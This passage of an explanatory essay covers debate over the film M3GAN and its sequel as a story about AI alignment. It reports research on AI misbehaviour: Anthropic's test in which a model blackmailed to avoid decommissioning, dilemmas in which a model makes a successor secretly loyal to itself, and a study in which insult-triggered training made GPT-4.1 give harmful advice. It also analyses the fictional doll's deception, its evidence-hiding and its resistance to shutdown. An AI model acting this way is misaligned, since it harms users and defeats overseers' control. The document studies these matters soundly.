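The Grey Matter argues that the lack of competition makes the right decision too obvious. If Gemma abandons the project, she loses a likely promotion and her boss gets a little less rich. The blog would have preferred a story in which someone was dying of cancer and Megan worked on a cure while Cady slept, so that switching the doll off meant giving up something important. It also doubts that real developers could stop so easily. At the time, Google was treating ChatGPT as a "code red" because better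 search from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, threatened its main source of income. Other companies, open-source groups and governments were not far behind.

In 2023 Mowshowitz thought that AI labs did not take the goal of not killing everyone "remotely seriously". Three years later Anthropic wrote that fully aligning highly intelligent models was still unsolved, and that its tests could not yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Anthropic also thought that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic.

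### Are the characters too stupid?

A LessWrong commenter who had not seen the film concluded from the review that the script was poor. The commenter said the characters seemed to be "holding idiot balls", meaning they act stupidly because the plot requires it, and that the story would have ended at once if anyone in charge had behaved even semi-realistically. Mowshowitz partly agrees, since a person brilliant enough to build Megan ought to notice more. But he excuses Gemma because she is recovering from trauma, under heavy pressure, and too proud of her invention to want to see its faults.

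Others defended the characters more firmly. One commenter noted that Gemma and her assistants had a reason to ignore the early warnings, which were not blatant, because they would lose their jobs if the doll failed. The same person found the risks stupid but plausible, because real companies were trying to build general AI without even pretending to care about alignment. Another said that it is hard to believe people can be so stupid "even when you're surrounded by very bright people being exactly that stupid". This commenter added that Funki's engineers had at least not had critics shouting at them about their mistakes for twenty years, and that a film that included the critics would be too implausible to watch. In the laboratory, Gemma had just tricked a terrifying machine into letting her switch it off, so she could hardly be blamed for not guessing that it was faking.

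A Strange Horizons reviewer, who had just taken a series of computer science exams and expected the film to be trash, was surprised by how coherent its technical dialogue was. The reviewer found the creators believable and did not think they caused the disaster through ignorance. This competence is compatible with Mowshowitz's complaint, because an engineer can know exactly how a machine works without considering what it might do to other people. Aaronson called Gemma's carelessness more a technical failing than an ethical one, but The Grey Matter wrote that she should definitely go to prison.

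The defence works best for the early part of the story, when the doll is charming and there is little evidence against it. It is much weaker once the team suspects the doll of killing, has it on a workbench, and connects it to the network.

### What audiences might learn

If Gemma's mistakes are too glaring, viewers may conclude that an AI whose makers take no precautions will go on a murder spree, but that with a little effort everything will be fine. Mowshowitz lists this among the harms the film could do. He had in mind Aaronson's joke about ordering a doll as soon as the company had mostly fixed the murders. He knew Aaronson was joking but thought the reasoning behind the joke was common, and Aaronson's post filled him with dread that even well-meaning people working on the problem saw solutions "where there is only despair".

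Aaronson had a similar worry about films. He wrote that when a script needs a disaster and blames it on some trivial omission, the explanation often interferes with the lesson. He asked whether the moral of *Jurassic Park* is that anyone opening a live dinosaur park should have backup power for the electric fences. The Grey Matter similarly concluded that *M3GAN*, though it is about how hard alignment is, makes alignment look far easier than it is.

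Mowshowitz thinks an attentive viewer can see that the film points to the deeper difficulties, but he wasn't sure he would have noticed them himself if he hadn't spent years on the subject. One commenter thought the film was great for anyone who had read the review first, and said they might otherwise have dismissed it as "a pile of tripe".

Another commenter considered whether a character could explain the problem on screen. *Jurassic Park* tried this with Ian Malcolm, Jeff Goldblum's mathematician, whose line "Life finds a way" amounts to a warning that the park's creators had not thought hard enough about how their precautions could fail. The commenter believed that basically nobody had found it convincing. A sharper script might have someone answer Gemma's assistant with "no, you took every precaution that you imagined necessary", and add that reality was now proving them wrong. The commenter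 expected even this to end up on a list of snarky quotations, but allowed that it might do some good, just as *Dilbert* cartoons supposedly improved some bosses' behaviour by giving office workers an anonymous way to mock bad decisions.

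## Whether the last act makes sense

Aaronson's other complaint is about the ending. For most of the film the doll kills only to protect Cady, and he thought its first victims were so unpleasant that part of the audience would guiltily take its side. In the last fifth it tries to kill almost everyone around it, and finally it attacks Cady herself. The best he could say for this was that it is knowing and campy. He imagined the screenwriters reluctantly giving in to focus groups that wanted a senseless rampage.

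Some of the rampage follows from Megan's goal, since Megan cannot protect Cady while switched off. The attack on Cady is much harder to explain, and so is Megan's habit of taunting its victims, which protects nobody. William Gasarch, commenting under Aaronson's review, wondered how any ending could have been both logical and satisfying, and suggested a television series, which wouldn't need a real ending.

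Mowshowitz explains the last act in two ways that are hard to combine, suggesting either that Megan hardly plans at all or that it plans better than anyone in the film suspects.

### A doll that copies people

Megan runs on a "generative model" trained on the recordings from Funki's robotic pets. Mowshowitz assumes that this model descends from the large language models behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. As Halberstadt pointed out, such a system can have habits without a goal and produce whatever usually follows in similar situations.

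The recordings mostly show children, who seldom plan far ahead. Mowshowitz thinks this is why Megan deals with each threat as it comes and never works towards anything larger. Children also dislike being told to be quiet or to stop what they are doing, so Megan could have learned its resistance to the off switch from them. Its schemes become more elaborate over the film. He expects it would eventually have learned long-term strategy, but Gemma and Cady destroy its body first.

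Mowshowitz also explains M3GAN's gloating mainly as imitation. People who kill in films, in games and often in real life gloat and explain their wicked plans, so a machine that imitates people will do it too. He adds that gloating might have a use, since a frightened victim freezes. M3GAN also learns from Gemma's careless remarks about death and the neighbour's dog. He saw something similar in ChatGPT, which seemed to him to get less useful as it was trained on more feedback from inconsistent humans.

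The recordings are a weak point in this account. The robotic pets presumably never recorded a murder, so Megan must have learned to gloat from make-believe and whatever was on television. A child pretending to be a monster may gloat, but the film never connects that kind of play to Megan's behavior.

### How well Megan hides the killings

A careful killer would also avoid police attention, and Mowshowitz goes through the deaths to see how far Megan tries to do so. It buries the neighbour's dog, and nobody suspects Megan. He doubts that it meant to kill the bully, or even to tear his ear, and thinks it was probably defending itself and Cady and trying to scare the boy into silence. Megan tells the boy that this is the part where he runs, and he runs into the road, where a car was unlikely to kill him. Megan then erases the recordings, though a better schemer would have replaced them with convincing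 fakes. The missing logs later add to Gemma's suspicions.

Mowshowitz finds the neighbour's death the hardest to justify. Megan kills her deliberately and has a motive, since the neighbour is behaving wildly and threatening Gemma and Cady. The police still don't suspect a doll, but an officer recognises Gemma from the earlier case and suggests a connection that Gemma would otherwise have missed. Mowshowitz can make sense of the killing only by assuming that Megan needs to hide its own existence and abilities and cannot yet consider more strategic ways to do so.

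Once Gemma knows, Megan tries to destroy the evidence and provide another explanation for the deaths. Mowshowitz calls much of this ham-fisted and doubts that it would have fooled forensic experts, but finds it believable that Megan would not know that.

All this fits a machine that learned from children. Megan covers up what she has done, as a child hides a broken vase, but she does not plan ahead so that there is nothing to hide. Most children could not fake a colleague's voice on the phone, but doing so takes skill more than foresight.

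### Do real models copy characters?

In early 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that real language models would never behave like a killer robot in a film unless the context suggested that they were the villain of an AI horror movie. Anthropic later explained its blackmail results in much the same way. It found that Claude misbehaved more in one such test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model had stepped out of its usual character. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This does not prove that fictional villains caused the blackmail, because good examples might reduce it whatever the cause.

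In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

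The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the current AI's goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

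| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of hostile AI therefore made the model slightly worse in familiar situations and no worse in new ones. Removing the discussion of AI helped more, but the filter also took out neutral discussion, so hostile portrayals may not explain the whole effect. After the kind of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model that had read the extra hostile documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They had the resources for only one training run per model, and the models were far smaller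 than commercial ones.

Megan, however, learned from recordings of people. The experiment closest to its case is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude, and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. An automated tester then chatted with the model about subjects such as medicine, cooking and home safety. When the tester insulted it midway, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, in one case recommending bypassing a kitchen circuit breaker. It never gave harmful advice when the tester stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude tester.

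So a few stories about spiteful people can make an AI that is spiteful only when someone provokes it. Megan, too, is charming until somebody gets in its way. But the same researchers found that a model takes after some characters more than others. They trained one on stories in which helpful people started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive people talked about crows. The model picked up the helpful people's habit. That result suggests a devoted companion should take after the patient parents in Funki's recordings more than the sulking children, unless Megan, which looks and sounds like a girl, identified with the children.

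Imitation explains the taunts and the short-sighted killings well. It can explain the attack on Cady only as a tantrum, which is believable but doesn't fit Aaronson's idea of a machine faithfully pursuing its objective.

### Megan as a master planner

In Mowshowitz's second answer, M3GAN keeps her objective. He half-jokingly calls this answer a "galaxy brained take", internet slang for reasoning so clever that it has lost touch with common sense.

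In the more modest version, Megan realises by the third act that Gemma will expose it as a killer and that Cady will lose it, which would hurt Cady badly. It therefore tries to cripple Gemma and turn Cady against her. The plan fails when Cady sides with her aunt and fights back, because she would tell people what happened unless Megan harmed her even more. Since Cady will lose the doll anyway, the kindest thing Megan can still do is make her glad to be rid of it.

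On this reading, "I have a new primary user now: me" is a lie that helps Cady by convincing her that Megan cares only about itself. She then has much less to mourn than if she thought Megan still loved her, which would leave her grieving and torn. It is like shouting at a beloved stray dog so that it will go off with a family who can keep it. Megan also calls Cady an "ungrateful bitch" and starts a fight that brings aunt and niece together. As Mowshowitz remembers the scene, Megan never puts either of them in real danger, assuming it does everything on purpose.

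In the full version, Megan intended this from the start and committed the murders to be caught. The scandal ends the product launch and unites Cady with Gemma. If Megan has also copied itself out of its body, it can look after Cady unseen, which may matter because Gemma is probably in a lot of trouble. Mowshowitz thinks the strategic reading leaves fewer plot holes than the unstrategic one. He also says the film-makers clearly don't expect audiences to read the film this way and probably didn't intend it.

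The full version has its own problem. Megan could have stopped the launch by breaking down in front of Funki's board, which would have spared Cady a great deal of terror. A planner this good, with Cady's feelings as its objective, should have noticed that option.

### Could the explanation ever fail?

Aaronson replied in a note added to his review. He admired the ingenuity but worried that, as in Talmudic exegesis (commentary in which Jewish scholars reconcile difficulties in their texts), doing this was "just a question of effort and cleverness", whatever the film had shown.

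This is a strong objection to the full version of the theory, because nothing Megan did with the recordings could have counted against it. Megan erased them, and if it planned to be caught, the suspicious gap was a clue left for Gemma. If it had left the recordings intact, they would have been a more obvious clue. If it had forged them perfectly, a defender of the theory could say that it was not ready to be caught yet.

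The modest version is easier to disprove, because it requires that Megan never seriously endangers Cady in the final fight. A viewer can rewatch the scene, and a blow that Cady survived only by luck would be good evidence against this version. Evidence could also count against the imitation answer, though people do so many things that an imitator could do almost anything. A long, patient scheme would be hard to reconcile with imitation, but a viewer can find one in the first film only by already assuming the full version. Imitation is therefore the better of the two explanations, even though it makes the attack on Cady look rather arbitrary.

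The reader Dan Staley saw a different lesson in Aaronson's note. If people can find a reason why any act would serve Megan's goal, he asked, couldn't a real AI do the same? Even an AI no smarter than a person could talk itself into any course of action and believe it was pursuing its objective.

A model in Anthropic's blackmail test reasoned rather like this, calling the use of the affair "an ethical gray area" and then arguing that it could not serve American interests once decommissioned. Staley's "any" is probably too strong. If a route planner is told to minimise minutes, there is no room to argue that a slower road is quicker, because travel time can be measured. An AI told to "protect Cady from emotional harm" has far more room for argument.

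### What the sequel confirmed

Mowshowitz read the last shot of the first film as a sign that Megan had uploaded itself and survived. He added that a sequel might confirm this or might simply have someone stupid enough to build another doll. Both happen in *M3GAN 2.0*, which opened in June 2025. Megan has survived through a backup in Gemma's smart home, which Paste notes the first film had hinted at, and a secret branch of the Pentagon has an android assassin called AMELIA, built from Megan's design.

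Hyman Rosen, a commenter under Aaronson's review, had also come close. He expected that Megan had escaped through the smart-home system and that a rival toymaker would build copies from its code. He hoped the escaped version would learn ethics and fight these more primitive toys. In the film, the copy is a weapon stronger than the original. Rosen also expected Gemma to be in prison for murder, but she is an author who campaigns for AI regulation.

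Mowshowitz also predicted that a sequel would probably contradict his theories about the ending, and it largely does. Megan tells Cady that it sincerely regrets what it did. In the sequel's trailer, when Gemma brings up Megan's threats to pull out her tongue and put her in a wheelchair, Megan replies, "I was upset!" This sounds much more like a child who lashed out than a planner who staged a fight. A defender of the strategic reading could say Megan is still lying, but by then it wants Gemma to give it a new body, and claiming it had sacrificed itself for Cady would have helped its case.

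He also predicted that sequels would by default become stupider, more generic horror films that dealt much worse with AI. He was wrong about the genre. KQED describes an action film with wingsuits, neural implants and a vault heist, and doubts that the change is an improvement. BFI's favourable review, *M3GAN 2.0*, compares the film to *Terminator 2*. Megan becomes the hero and sacrifices its body to stop AMELIA, though a second backup keeps it alive.

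Mowshowitz was right to expect a decline in the sequel. The Rotten Tomatoes critics' consensus on *M3GAN 2.0* is that the turn to action was no improvement, and the film scored 54 on Metacritic, down from 72 for the first. It took $39.1 million worldwide, a little over a fifth of what the first one made. Producer Jason Blum said afterwards that they had thought they could do anything with Megan, including change her genre.

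The plot also supports his view of how the film handles AI, which reviews and takings do not measure. AMELIA first appears to be a rogue machine, then turns out to be a drone controlled by an anti-AI activist who wants to frighten governments into banning the technology. After a reboot it does become self-aware and immediately plans human extinction, like the stock robots Aaronson had praised the first film for avoiding. Megan agrees to help after Cady urges it to do the right thing regardless of its programming. This suggests that a heartfelt talk can align an AI, which gives viewers even more reason to think the problem is easy.

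Months before the official sequel opened, Mowshowitz looked back on the films of 2024 and called *Subservience*, about a domestic android named Alice, the "spiritual sequel to Megan". He conceded that it is not a good film by ordinary standards, but he thought it was logically consistent and got the details of AI remarkably right. He insisted that Alice's objective never changes and that the android never wants anything for itself, which he found scarier than if its goals had changed.
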